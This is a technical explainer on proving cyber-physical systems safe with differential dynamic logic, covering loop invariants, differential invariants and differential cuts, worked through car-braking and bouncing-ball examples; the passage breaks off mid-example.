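# Loop invariants and differential invariants: where the difficulty lies in proving cyber-physical systems safe

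## What does it mean to prove a cyber-physical system safe?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical processes. Examples include cars with adaptive cruise control, airliners, trains, surgical robots and power plants. The software acts in discrete steps, while the physical process changes continuously. To reason about both at once, engineers describe the machine as a hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines discrete steps with continuous change. In a model of a car, a discrete step might switch on the brakes, and a differential equation then gives the rates at which position and speed change until the next step.

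Proving a cyber-physical system safe means showing, by reasoning that a computer can check line by line, that no behaviour of its model ever reaches a bad state, such as a collision or a train beyond its signal. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for stating such claims, with rules for proving them. The rules break a safety proof into small parts almost mechanically, except at loops and differential equations, where a person or a program has to supply an invariant, a property that stays true once it is true.

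### Why testing does not settle the matter

A single failed test is excellent evidence that a machine is unsafe, and it gives engineers a concrete case to debug. Successful tests are much weaker evidence that the machine is safe. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), André Platzer, who devised dL, attributes this to the number of possible states. Position and speed are real numbers, so even a car on a straight road has uncountably many states, and any finite set of tests leaves almost all of them untried. Running time is also unlimited, since a controller repeats its decision for as long as the engine runs, but every test has to end.

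Mistakes also surface late. In one of Platzer's examples, a car following another accelerates for a little too long, and by the time it brakes, its brakes and engine can no longer prevent a crash. The mistake happened earlier, when a tester would have seen two cars driving normally. Exhaustive computer search works well for systems with finitely many states, but for hybrid systems it may never end.

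A proof treats the speed, the braking strength and the number of passes through the control loop as symbols, so one argument covers all their values. But it proves safety only for the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates this with a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car.kyx" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. The proof applies to the machine only as far as the model describes the machine adequately.

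### Hybrid programs

dL models a hybrid system as a hybrid program, a short computer program that can contain differential equations. A state assigns a real number to each variable. Six basic constructs are enough to build all the others.

- `x := e` is an assignment. The variable x jumps at once to the value of the expression e, and no time passes.
- `?Q` is a test. If the condition Q is true, the program carries on with nothing changed. If Q is false, that run ends there and drops out of consideration.
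- `x′ = f(x) & Q` is a differential equation with a domain constraint. The variable x changes continuously at the rate f(x), for any length of time including zero, but only while the condition Q holds.
- `α ∪ β` is a choice. Either α runs or β runs, and the notation leaves open which.
- `α; β` is a sequence: α runs, then β.
- `α*` is a repetition. The program α runs any number of times, possibly not at all.

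A variable keeps its value unless a statement changes it. Familiar programming constructs can be written as combinations of simpler statements. For example, "if Q then α else β" is `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`, where ¬ means "not". The operator ∪ allows either branch, but exactly one passes its test in any given state.

The model deliberately leaves open the choices, the number of repetitions and the duration of motion. Nobody knows when the car in front will brake, so the model has to allow for braking at any moment. Designers also leave their own controller's decisions open. A real cruise controller may weigh gear, fuel mixture and passenger comfort before it speeds up, but a model that allows the car either to accelerate or to brake omits these factors. A safety proof for this model then covers every controller whose behavior the model allows.

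Tests and domain constraints need more care, because both remove runs from the model, and a safety proof doesn't cover the removed runs. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. The first model puts "speed at most the set speed" into the domain constraint, so that continuous motion is interrupted at the limit and the controller can react. The safety property is provable, but it remains provable with a faulty controller that always accelerates, because the constraint makes speeding impossible in the model. The corrected model offers a choice between two copies of the motion, one for speeds up to the limit and one for speeds from the limit upwards. The property can then still be proved for the sensible controller but not for the faulty one.

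### The box formula

Formulas of dL contain comparisons between polynomials, the usual logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers. To describe how a machine behaves, dL adds the box formula `[α]P`, which is true in a state if P holds after every possible run of the hybrid program α from that state. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩P` is true if P holds after at least one run. Engineers use boxes mostly for safety, and diamonds to show that a system can reach a desired state.

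A box formula that requires a control loop to be safe after every run also rules out a crash in the middle of a run. A differential equation may stop at any moment and a loop may stop after any number of passes, so every moment of the motion is the end of some run.

Most safety claims have the form `A → [α*]P`, which means that if A is true at the start, P is true after any number of repetitions of α, whatever happens in each one. Here A describes the conditions under which the machine may be switched on, α is one round of control and motion, and P is the property that must always hold. Boxes and diamonds can also be nested. For example, `[α]⟨β⟩P` means that whatever α does, β can then reach a state where P is true.

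A formula is valid if it is true in every state, and so for all values of its variables. Quesel and colleagues considered a car that may accelerate without restriction, assuming only that it starts before a stop sign, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to look for a counterexample. It found a car 23 units before the sign with a speed of 986 and an acceleration of 38, which is 75.79 units past the sign a tenth of a time unit later. No road car goes that fast, but the counterexample counts because the formula did not limit the car's speed.

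### A car that must stop in time

The standard small example of a control problem in dL is a car on a straight road. It is at position x with speed v and must not pass a point m, say a stop light. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b. (From here on A is this number and no longer an assumption.) The controller gets to act at least every ε seconds. As a hybrid program, which Platzer's 2012 survey gives in this form apart from the names, the car is:

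```
car  =  ( ((?safe; a := A) ∪ a := −b);
          t := 0;
          x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε )*
```

The top line is the controller. It sets the acceleration a either to A, if the condition abbreviated as "safe" holds, or to −b. Braking has no test, so it is always available.

The middle line resets a clock t to zero.

The bottom line is the physics. Position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate a, and the clock advances at rate 1. The domain constraint `v ≥ 0` keeps a braking car from rolling backwards once it has stopped, and `t ≤ ε` ends the motion after at most ε seconds, so that control returns to the top line. The star repeats the whole. (Quesel and colleagues add a third branch to the controller, with zero acceleration for a car already at rest. In the shorter version a stopped car that goes on braking cannot let any time pass, which is odd but does no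 harm to safety.)

The model needs a clock because, without a bound on reaction time, the car could accelerate indefinitely before the controller ran again. An event-triggered model instead interrupts the motion exactly when the car reaches its last safe braking point, so that the controller can act. Such models are easier to prove safe, but implementing one faithfully would require a sensor that measures position and speed continuously. Real sensors report at intervals, and ε is the longest interval the design allows.

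What remains is the condition for accelerating, which Quesel and colleagues derive from the worst case. Suppose the car accelerates now and the controller acts again only after the full ε seconds. By then the car has covered vε + Aε²/2 and is travelling at v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/2b. The two distances together must fit into the remaining m − x. Multiplying by 2b and collecting terms gives

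`safe  =  2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)`

(Platzer's survey prints x − m on the left, which is a sign error.) A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.5, needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at once. If it first accelerates for half a second, it travels 10.25 metres in that time and then needs 44.1 metres to stop, 54.35 in all. At 50 metres from the light, the car could still stop with 10 metres to spare, but the program does not let it accelerate because the next chance to brake might come too late.

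The safety formula for the car is

`v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →  [car] x ≤ m`

The formula means that if the car starts with enough room to stop, its acceleration rate is not negative and its brakes work, then no run of the program takes it past m. The inequality at the front requires the stopping distance v²/2b to fit into the remaining road. Platzer shows that, for a car with nonnegative speed, this condition holds in exactly those states from which immediate braking keeps the car from passing m. If the car starts in any other state, no controller can stop it in time. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, a page on Platzer's website, applies the same formula to a train, with m as the end of the stretch of track that a radio control centre has released to it.

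A car that never moves would also satisfy the safety formula. Platzer therefore adds a second formula, using the diamond modality, to express that for every point p on the road, the stop light can be placed so that some run of the program brings the car to p or beyond. The safety formula is harder to prove, and its proof depends on a loop invariant.

### Proofs, and what is left at the end of one

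A proof in dL is a finite sequence of steps that ends in the formula to be proved. Each step is an axiom or applies a fixed rule to formulas already established. The rules are sound if every provable formula is valid, and complete if every valid formula is provable.

Soundness is essential, and logicians can establish it by checking each axiom and each rule once. The length of a proof then doesn't matter, because every step preserves truth. Platzer reports in his 2019 overview that he and several colleagues have repeated this check for dL in two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. dL is complete only in a relative sense, meaning that every valid formula has a proof if we take the valid formulas of some smaller part of the logic as given.

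The rules for boxes replace a formula about a program with formulas about smaller programs, and once the proof has dealt with every loop and every differential equation, no programs are left. What remains are statements of real arithmetic, which involve only polynomials, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers over the real numbers. Platzer (2012), in *Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives a small example with a car that does nothing but brake. The question of whether it stays before m comes down to

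`∀t ≥ 0 (x + vt − (b/2)t² ≤ m)`

that is, whether its position at every later time t is at most m. For a car that starts before m with nonnegative speed and working brakes, this is equivalent to `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`, in which the time t no longer appears. The elimination of t is no lucky accident of the example. Alfred Tarski proved that a mechanical procedure, quantifier elimination, can remove the quantifiers from any statement of real arithmetic and so decide whether it is true. The corresponding problem for whole numbers has no such procedure. A dL proof that gets as far as real arithmetic therefore ends in questions that a computer can in principle always answer, though in the worst case at enormous cost.

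### Where the logic comes from

Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic in 1976 to reason about ordinary computer programs, and David Harel and others developed it. Platzer extended it to programs that contain differential equations and compute with real numbers, first in a 2007 paper and then in the journal article that became the main reference, *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (2008). The theorem prover KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera, now implements dL. A user or an automatic search procedure proposes the steps of a proof. According to the KeYmaera X website, soundness depends only on a core of about 2,000 lines of code, so an error in the search code can make a proof attempt fail but cannot make the core accept an invalid step. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover to neural networks that steer cars on a highway,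 and *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies it to a component of the Autoware self-driving system.

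## How does a proof take a control loop apart, and why does it need a loop invariant?

The safety formula for the car has the form `Init → [α*]P`. Init stands for the starting conditions `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`, `A ≥ 0` and `b > 0`, α is one round of control and motion, and P is `x ≤ m`. A proof works backwards from this formula, replacing programs with smaller programs until only real arithmetic is left. These replacements are routine for the loop body but not for the star, which repeats the body any number of times.

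### Axioms for everything inside the loop

Platzer (2012), in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems*, gives these axioms for assignment, test, choice and sequence:

```
[x := e] p(x)   ↔   p(e)
[?Q] P          ↔   (Q → P)
[α ∪ β] P       ↔   [α]P ∧ [β]P
[α; β] P        ↔   [α][β]P
```

The sign ↔ means that the two sides are true in exactly the same states.

- **Assignment.** The new value goes into the formula in place of the variable. For example, `[v := v + 1] v ≤ 10` becomes `v + 1 ≤ 10`.
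- **Test.** If Q is false, the test has no runs, so nothing can go wrong and both sides are true. If Q is true, the test changes nothing and both sides come down to P.
- **Choice.** Every run of `α ∪ β` is a run of α or a run of β, so P has to hold after both.
- **Sequence.** P holds after α and then β if, wherever α ends, P holds after every run of β from there.

Applied to the car's controller, with P(a) as any formula about the acceleration it sets, the axioms give:

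```
    [(?safe; a := A) ∪ a := −b] P(a)
↔   [?safe; a := A] P(a)  ∧  [a := −b] P(a)          choice
↔   [?safe][a := A] P(a)  ∧  [a := −b] P(a)          sequence
↔   (safe → [a := A] P(a))  ∧  [a := −b] P(a)        test
↔   (safe → P(A))  ∧  P(−b)                          assignment, twice
```

The controller has disappeared. What is left to show is that accelerating is acceptable whenever the test succeeds, and that braking is always acceptable.

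These steps require no ingenuity because the outermost operator of a program determines which axiom applies. The process stops because the programs on the right side of each axiom are always smaller. Each axiom is an equivalence, so, as Platzer explains in his 2019 overview, a proof can replace one side with the other anywhere inside a larger formula. Therefore, if the last line is false in some state, the first line was already false there.

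Platzer's lecture notes *Control Loops & Invariants* (2013) compare the sequence axiom with an older rule. To show that B holds after `α; β`, the older rule requires an intermediate condition E, a proof that α always ends in E, and a proof that β leads from E to B. Someone has to choose E, and a bad choice makes the attempt fail even if the claim is true. The sequence axiom avoids this guess by using `[β]B` as the intermediate condition.

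The remaining part of the loop body is the motion. Solving the car's differential equation gives a position of `x + vs + as²/2` and a speed of `v + as` after s seconds. An axiom therefore lets us replace the motion with an assignment of these values, preceded by a "for all" over the durations s that respect the domain constraint. Most differential equations have no polynomial solution, so the next section covers how to reason about motion without solving the equation.

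### Why unrolling a loop never ends

Repetition also has an axiom that is an equivalence:

`[α*]P  ↔  P ∧ [α][α*]P`

P holds after any number of passes if it holds now and if, after one pass, it still holds after any number of further passes. But α* is back on the right-hand side, inside a longer formula. Using the axiom three times and separating the parts gives

`P ∧ [α]P ∧ [α][α]P ∧ [α][α][α][α*]P`

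The first three parts contain no loop, so the other axioms can handle them. The last part contains the original loop, which remains however many times we unroll it.

Unrolling is still a good way to find mistakes. Suppose a designer forgets about reaction time and lets the car accelerate whenever `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`, meaning it could stop in time if it braked at once. Take b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.5, and start the car at 10 metres per second, 10 metres before the light, which is exactly its stopping distance. The test succeeds and the car accelerates for half a second, which leaves it 4.75 metres from the light at 11 metres per second. In the next pass it brakes for half a second and ends up 12.5 centimetres past the light. So P is true at the start and after this first pass, but `[α][α]P` is false, and therefore the claim about the loop is false too.

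This method is called bounded model checking, and Platzer notes that engineers have used it very successfully for finite-state systems. But if the controller is correct, unrolling finds no counterexample and never completes the proof.

### The loop rule

The way out is to bring back the intermediate condition. To prove `[α][α]P`, one can look for a condition E₁ that holds after the first pass and guarantees P after the second. For more passes one would need E₂, E₃ and so on, with a proof that each pass leads from one condition to the next. But every pass runs the same program, so it is worth trying the same condition every time. The endless list of proofs then shrinks to three. The usual name for the condition is J, and J is the loop invariant:

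```
Start:   Init → J
Step:    J → [α]J
Goal:    J → P
```

The loop rule lets us conclude `Init → [α*]P` from these, because J is true at the start, each pass keeps it true, and P is true wherever J is. A property that satisfies Step is called inductive, meaning that if it is true before a pass, it is true after every possible run of that pass.

"Every state" includes states that the machine never reaches. This is the price of the rule, and it is easiest to see by comparing the rule with the induction axiom behind it:

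`[α*]P  ↔  P ∧ [α*](P → [α]P)`

The axiom is an equivalence, and it requires a pass to preserve P only in states that the loop can reach, but its right-hand side still contains the loop. The loop rule removes the loop by requiring preservation in every state. A later set of slides by Platzer, also called *Control Loops & Invariants*, points out that this can lose information. So if Step fails for some candidate J, the machine may still be safe, and J may be the wrong candidate.

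For the same reason, a proof of Step may not use the starting conditions. Platzer illustrates this with the loop `(x := x + 1)*`, started at x = 0, and the false claim that x never exceeds 1. The claim is true at the start. If we could still assume x = 0 in Step, one pass would give x = 1, which satisfies the claim, and we would wrongly conclude that the claim holds after any number of passes. The second pass makes x equal to 2. The proof may keep only assumptions about quantities that the loop never changes, such as `b > 0` and `A ≥ 0` for the car.

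### Why "x ≤ m" does not work for the car

The safety property itself, `x ≤ m`, does not work as J. It makes Goal trivial, and Start holds because the starting conditions leave room to stop, but Step fails. A car one metre before the light at 10 metres per second satisfies `x ≤ m`, but with b = 5 it needs 10 metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it crosses the light after about a tenth of a second.

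The example shows that `x ≤ m` is not inductive. It doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because a car that starts with enough room never gets into this state. Position alone does not determine whether the car can still stop, so J has to mention speed.

How should it? Quesel and colleagues start from the one option that the controller always has, which is to brake. Under braking the speed after s seconds is v − bs, which reaches zero at s = v/b. In that time the car covers

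`v·(v/b) − (b/2)·(v/b)²  =  v²/2b`

It stops in time if `x + v²/2b ≤ m`. Multiplying by 2b and rearranging gives

`J  =  v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`

They also show how to get the condition from a failed proof. For the car that may accelerate without restriction, the proof attempt in KeYmaera got stuck because the claim is false. Quantifier elimination then turned what was left to prove into conditions on the variables, and only one of these was compatible with the assumptions. In the notation used here, it was `b ≥ v²/(2m − 2x)`, which is J rearranged, provided the car is still before the sign.

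### The proof for the car

Once we have J, the proofs of Start and Goal are short. J is one of the starting conditions, so Start holds. For Goal, v² is never negative, so J implies `2b(m − x) ≥ 0`, and since b is positive, x is at most m.

The step case, `J → [α]J`, is the hard part of the proof. The axioms for the controller split it into a braking case and an accelerating case, and solving the differential equation reduces each to arithmetic. In both cases s is the duration of the motion, so it lies between 0 and ε. The domain constraint also guarantees that v is nonnegative throughout the motion, including at the start.

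**Braking.** After s seconds the speed is v − bs and the position is x + vs − bs²/2. Putting these into the two sides of J gives

```
(v − bs)²                    =   v²  −  2bvs + b²s²
2b(m − (x + vs − bs²/2))     =   2b(m − x)  −  2bvs + b²s²
```

Braking changes v² and 2b(m − x) by the same amount, so if v² was at most 2b(m − x) before the car braked, it still is, however long the car brakes. The program can therefore allow braking without a test.

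**Accelerating.** Now the speed after s seconds is v + As and the position is x + vs + As²/2. J has to hold for these values:

`(v + As)²  ≤  2b(m − x − vs − As²/2)`

Multiplying out and moving everything that contains s to the left gives

`v² + (A + b)(As² + 2sv)  ≤  2b(m − x)`

The left side grows with s, because A and v are not negative and b is positive. The worst case is therefore s = ε, where the inequality is exactly the controller's test, `2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)`. If the test passes, J holds at every moment until the controller's next turn, which comes at most ε later. This completes Step and the proof that no run of the program takes the car past m.

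As an example of the last step, let b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.5 again, and let the car travel at 10 metres per second. The right side of the test is 100 + 7 × (0.5 + 10) = 173.5. Dividing by 2b = 10 gives 17.35, so the car may accelerate only if at least 17.35 metres remain. Suppose exactly 17.35 metres remain. In half a second the car covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. It then has 12.1 metres left, which is exactly its stopping distance at that speed (121/10), so a looser test would let the car violate J.

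The test and the invariant both compare the remaining road with a distance, but the test would not work as an invariant because it can be true before acceleration and false afterwards. After the half second in the example, the test would require 20.15 metres and only 12.1 remain.

Quesel and colleagues warn against simplifying the test to J plus a fixed safety margin for the reaction time. The proof covers every speed, and the distance a car travels during the reaction time grows with its speed, so no fixed margin is large enough. With the numbers above, the margin needed on top of the stopping distance is 7.35 metres at 10 metres per second and 14.35 metres at 20.

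In a theorem prover the user typically writes J next to the loop. Mitsch (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, prints a small KeYmaera X file for a car that must never roll backwards. The file has the annotation `@invariant(v>=0)` directly after the star, followed by a proof script whose loop step names the same formula and then splits into branches. The branch for Start closes at once, because the invariant is literally among the starting conditions, and quantifier elimination settles the branch for Goal. Quesel and colleagues recommend writing down invariants even where the prover could find them, since they document why a design works. (How often a prover does find them is a question for a later section.)

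### What makes a loop invariant hard to find

The car example makes finding an invariant look easier than it is. J appears in the claim as a starting condition because whoever wrote the claim had already worked out the stopping distance. If the claim covered only cars that start at rest before the light, it would still be true and J would still prove it, but J would not appear in the claim. Being at rest before the light would not work as an invariant, because it becomes false as soon as the car accelerates.

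An invariant has to satisfy demands that pull in opposite directions. It must be strong enough to imply safety and weak enough to be true at the start, and strengthening it or weakening it can each break Step. Platzer illustrates this with a loop that has no physics in it at all:

`(x := x + y;  y := x − 2y)*`

Each pass of the loop changes x to x + y and y to x − y, both computed from the old values. The loop starts with x ≥ 8 and y between 0 and 5, and the claim is that x never becomes negative. The claim is not inductive, meaning that a pass can break it. From x = 1 and y = −3, one pass makes x equal to −2. The starting condition is not inductive either, because from x = 8 and y = 0 a pass makes y equal to 8. Adding `y ≥ 0` to the claim is not enough, because from x = 1 and y = 3 a pass makes y equal to −2. The condition `x ≥ y ∧ y ≥ 0` is inductive. After a pass, the new y is not negative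 because x ≥ y, and the new x is at least the new y because y ≥ 0.

The idea of comparing x with y comes from working out what the loop does, and nothing in the claim suggests it. Three other candidates failed first, even though the program has only two assignments.

For physical systems, the missing idea is often the physical reason why the design is safe. An engineer would explain the controller by saying that the car can always still stop, and J is that explanation written as an inequality. So J changes when the physics changes. Quesel and colleagues also consider a car whose braking strength may lie anywhere between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B. The stopping distance in the safety condition then has to use b, since no stronger braking is guaranteed. When road conditions scale the braking force by an unknown factor whose worst value is d, the stopping distance becomes v²/(2bd).

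The software can change while the inequality stays the same. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) prove a car safe whose controller is a Java method. The method receives distance and speed as whole numbers of hundredths, so it works with rounded values. They verify the Java code in one prover and the motion in KeYmaera X, and combine the two results in a single loop proof. The formula for the motion still has `x + v²/2B ≤ s` as both an assumption and a conclusion, where s is the position of the stop sign and B the braking rate. The rounding affects only the controller's braking condition, which adds one unit to the speed and subtracts one from the distance.

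### A second case: the bouncing ball

In the car example the invariant at least resembles the claim. A bouncing ball shows how far apart the two can be. The ball starts at rest at height H and falls under gravity g, and when it reaches the ground its speed reverses, multiplied by a factor c. The hybrid program is

```
ball  =  ( x′ = v, v′ = −g & x ≥ 0;
           ((?x = 0; v := −c·v) ∪ ?x ≠ 0) )*
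```

where x is now the height. The claim is `0 ≤ x ≤ H`: the ball never falls through the floor and never rises above the point from which it fell. There is no speed in this claim. Platzer goes through several candidates for the invariant.

| Candidate | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| `x ≥ 0` | Goal fails, because x may be above H |
| `0 ≤ x ≤ H` | Step fails, because a ball moving upwards fast enough leaves the range |
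| `x = 0 ∧ v = 0` | Start fails if the ball starts above the ground |
| `x = 0 ∨ (x = H ∧ v = 0)` | Step fails, because the ball passes through the heights in between |
| `2gx = 2gH − v² ∧ x ≥ 0` | Nothing, provided that c = 1 and g > 0 |

The second candidate is the claim itself, and it fails for the same reason as `x ≤ m`. It allows a ball that is just below H and moving upwards fast.

The last candidate is conservation of energy. Multiplying its equation by half the ball's mass and rearranging gives potential energy plus kinetic energy equals the potential energy at the start. The equation links height to speed, so a ball near H can only be moving slowly. Goal follows because v² is never negative, which makes 2gx at most 2gH. The equation also stays true during the motion. After s seconds of flight, the ball has height x + vs − gs²/2 and speed v − gs, so both sides change by 2gvs − g²s².

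Step has to start from any state that satisfies the invariant, including a ball that has just bounced. The calculation therefore can't use the simpler height formula H − gs²/2, which describes only the ball's first fall, from rest at H. Platzer shows that a proof using this formula is wrong, although every line of it looks fine.

The proof needs a condition at the bounce that the claim left out. In the 2013 notes, Platzer first assumes only that c lies between 0 and 1. The proof then requires the equation to still hold when −cv replaces v, which happens only if c²v² = v². That is true for c = 1 but false for any ball that loses speed. He therefore adds c = 1 to the starting conditions, and also to the invariant, because Step cannot use the starting conditions. He has to do the same with g > 0, which Goal uses.

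But c = 1 describes a ball that bounces forever without losing height, which no real ball does, and the assumption is stronger than necessary. If we replace the equation with the inequality `2gx ≤ 2gH − v²`, we can prove Start, the motion and Goal as before. We can also prove the bounce for every c between 0 and 1, since a smaller speed only makes the right-hand side larger. So there were two ways to repair the stuck proof, adding an assumption about the ball or weakening the invariant, and we could not tell from the failed step alone which was right.

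## How can motion be proved safe without solving the differential equations?

The proofs for the car and the bouncing ball both replaced the motion with a solution of its differential equation. The axiom behind that step is

`[x′ = f(x)] P(x)  ↔  ∀t ≥ 0 [x := y(t)] P(x)`

where y is the solution that starts from the current value of x and t is the duration of the motion. If the equation has a domain constraint, only durations that respect it count, as in the proof for the car. The axiom needs a solution whose starting value is a symbol. Numerical methods compute the motion from one concrete state, and as Platzer points out, a proof has to cover uncountably many of them.

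### Why solving the equation rarely works

For the car, speed is a linear function of time and position a quadratic one, so replacing the differential equations with a jump to their solution leaves a statement of real arithmetic. This is rare. Platzer (2011) explains in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* that polynomial solutions arise from linear equations with constant coefficients whose coefficient matrix is nilpotent, meaning that some power of the matrix is zero. In the car, acceleration drives speed and speed drives position, without feedback. Systems with feedback usually don't have polynomial solutions.

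The simplest example is a rotation:

`x′ = y,  y′ = −x`

The point (x, y) circles the origin, and after time t its first coordinate is x cos t + y sin t. Real arithmetic does not include sine and cosine, and adding them makes it undecidable, because sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π. Formulas with sine can therefore define a copy of the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable.

Many differential equations have no closed-form solution, and where one exists, it may be far more complicated than the equation. For a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with friction, Platzer reports that the computer algebra system Mathematica produces six lines of exponentials for a single solution.

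### The equation as a loop body

Platzer and Tan (2018), in *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, compare a differential equation to the body of a loop. Both are short local descriptions of what happens next, but the long-run behaviour they produce can be very complicated. Solving the equation corresponds to unrolling the loop completely, which is impractical for most loops. Proofs about loops usually use induction instead, and induction has a counterpart for motion.

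The induction step for a loop compares the state before a pass with the state after it. Motion has no separate passes, because between any two moments there is always another. The induction step for motion therefore uses rates of change.

### The Lie derivative and the dI rule

Suppose the motion follows `x′ = f, y′ = g`, and p is a polynomial in x and y. The Lie derivative of p is

`p′  =  (∂p/∂x)·f  +  (∂p/∂y)·g`

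Each term multiplies the sensitivity of p to one variable by the rate at which that variable changes. We compute the sum by differentiating p with the ordinary sum and product rules, then substituting the right-hand sides of the differential equation for x′ and y′. The result is another polynomial. Platzer proves that its value equals the rate of change of p at every moment along every solution, so we can find that rate without knowing the solution.

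The dI rule uses this rate as its induction step:

```
Equation:     if  Q → p′ = 0  is valid,  then so is  p = 0 → [x′ = f(x) & Q] p = 0
Inequality:   if  Q → p′ ≥ 0  is valid,  then so is  p ≥ 0 → [x′ = f(x) & Q] p ≥ 0
```

The strict inequality `p > 0` also needs only `p′ ≥ 0`. The comparison `p ≤ q` is the same as `q − p ≥ 0`, so it needs `p′ ≤ q′`. When formulas are joined by "and" or "or", each part has to satisfy its own condition. This applies to "or" because the only part that was true at the start could become false during the motion. These conditions are statements of real arithmetic, so quantifier elimination can decide them.

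The proof has to show that p′ is nonnegative everywhere in Q because, without a solution, we don't know which states in Q the motion passes through. If p were nonnegative at the start and negative later, then by the mean value theorem p′ would have been negative at some moment in between. The motion stays in Q, so showing that p′ is nonnegative throughout Q rules this out.

**Rotation.** The claim is that a point that starts in the unit disc stays there, that is, `x² + y² ≤ 1` remains true. The Lie derivative of the left side is

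`2x·y + 2y·(−x)  =  0`

and the right side is constant, so the claim is proved. Sine and cosine never appear.

The damped oscillator is hardly more work. Its equation is `x′ = y, y′ = −ω²x − 2dωy`, where ω is the frequency it would have without friction and d measures the friction. Up to a constant factor, `ω²x² + y²` is its energy, and the Lie derivative is

`2ω²xy + 2y(−ω²x − 2dωy)  =  −4dωy²`

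This is never positive if ω and d are nonnegative, so one line of algebra, instead of six lines of exponentials, shows that the energy never rises above its starting value.

The braking car's loop invariant was `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`, and its motion under braking follows `x′ = v, v′ = −b`. The left side of the invariant changes at the rate 2v·(−b), and the right side at the rate 2b·(−v). Both are −2bv, so the inequality stays true. We reached the same result from the solution in the previous section, but only after some multiplying out. Both sides of the bouncing ball's energy equation also change at the same rate, 2gv, so that equation stays true as well.

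**The accelerating car.** Here the same invariant fails. With `v′ = A` the left side changes at the rate 2Av and the right side still at −2bv, so a moving car uses up its margin. The car is safe because it accelerates for at most ε seconds, and the differential invariant has to include the clock t:

`v² + (A + b)(A(ε − t)² + 2(ε − t)v)  ≤  2b(m − x)`

This is the controller's test with the remaining time ε − t in place of ε. The left side changes at the rate

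`2Av + (A + b)(−2A(ε − t) − 2v + 2A(ε − t))  =  2Av − 2(A + b)v  =  −2bv`

which is again the rate of the right side. The formula is true at t = 0 because the controller has just checked it. As long as t is at most ε, it implies the loop invariant, because the part added to v² is not negative. So the loop and the differential equation can need different invariants in the same proof.

### Why the proof may not assume the invariant

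The step case of the loop rule is `J → [α]J`, so its proof may assume J. It is tempting to allow the same for motion and check `p′ ≥ 0` only in states where `p ≥ 0`. Platzer gives a small counterexample:

`x′ = 1,  y′ = y`,  with the claim  `−(x − y)² ≥ 0`

The negative of a square is at least zero only if it is zero, so the claim is equivalent to x = y. The Lie derivative of the negative square is `−2(x − y)(1 − y)`. If we assume the claim, this derivative is zero and the condition seems to hold. But if the motion starts at x = y = 0, then y stays at 0 while x grows, and the claim fails immediately.

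The assumption gives the rate of change only on the line x = y. The rate is zero at the start, but p can still fall immediately afterwards, once the point has left the line and the assumption no longer applies. A pass of a loop is different because it is a complete step from one state to another.

Checking the rate only on the boundary, where p = 0, is unsound for the same reason. According to Platzer, a 2004 proposal for barrier certificates, functions whose zero level the motion cannot cross, included an assumption of this kind and later needed a correction.

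The assumption is sound if the invariant describes an open set, which excludes its boundary, such as `p > 0`. To leave this set, p would first have to fall to 0, but as long as p is positive, the assumption applies and p cannot fall. This version of the rule proves that x stays positive under `x′ = x`, where the Lie derivative is x itself and is known to be nonnegative only because the rule assumes `x > 0`.

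### Differential cuts

Sometimes the dI rule fails because the domain constraint contains too little information. Platzer gives this example:

`x′ = (x − 3)⁴ + y⁵,  y′ = y²`

The starting conditions are `x³ ≥ −1` and `y⁵ ≥ 0`, and the claim is that `x³ ≥ −1` stays true. Its Lie derivative is

`3x²·((x − 3)⁴ + y⁵)`

which is negative in some states. At x = 1 and y = −2 it is 3·(16 − 32) = −48. (The survey has 2x² where differentiation gives 3x², but the sign is the same.) Such states are irrelevant, since y starts out nonnegative and can only grow. But the dI rule has no access to the starting conditions, so the proof has to establish this fact separately.

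1. Prove that `y⁵ ≥ 0` stays true. Its Lie derivative is 5y⁴·y², which is never negative.
2. Add `y⁵ ≥ 0` to the domain constraint.
3. Prove that `x³ ≥ −1` stays true. The derivative now only has to be nonnegative where `y⁵ ≥ 0`, and there it is a product of nonnegative factors.

The step from 1 to 2 is a differential cut. If C holds throughout the motion within Q, the rest of the proof may use `Q ∧ C` as the domain constraint. Adding C removes no runs from the model, unlike the domain constraint that hid the faulty cruise control, because the proof has already shown that every run satisfies C. Platzer and Tan compare a differential cut to refining a loop's guard, the condition under which the loop keeps running.

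Once cuts have made the domain constraint strong enough to imply the claim, the proof can drop the differential equation. This last step, called differential weakening, is sound because the motion never leaves its domain constraint.

A cut looks like a convenience, a lemma that one could also fold into a single larger invariant. In ordinary logic that is true, since Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that any proof with lemmas can do without them, though it may become much longer. Platzer proved that differential cuts are different. His example is

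`x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0  →  [x′ = y, y′ = 1] (x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0)`

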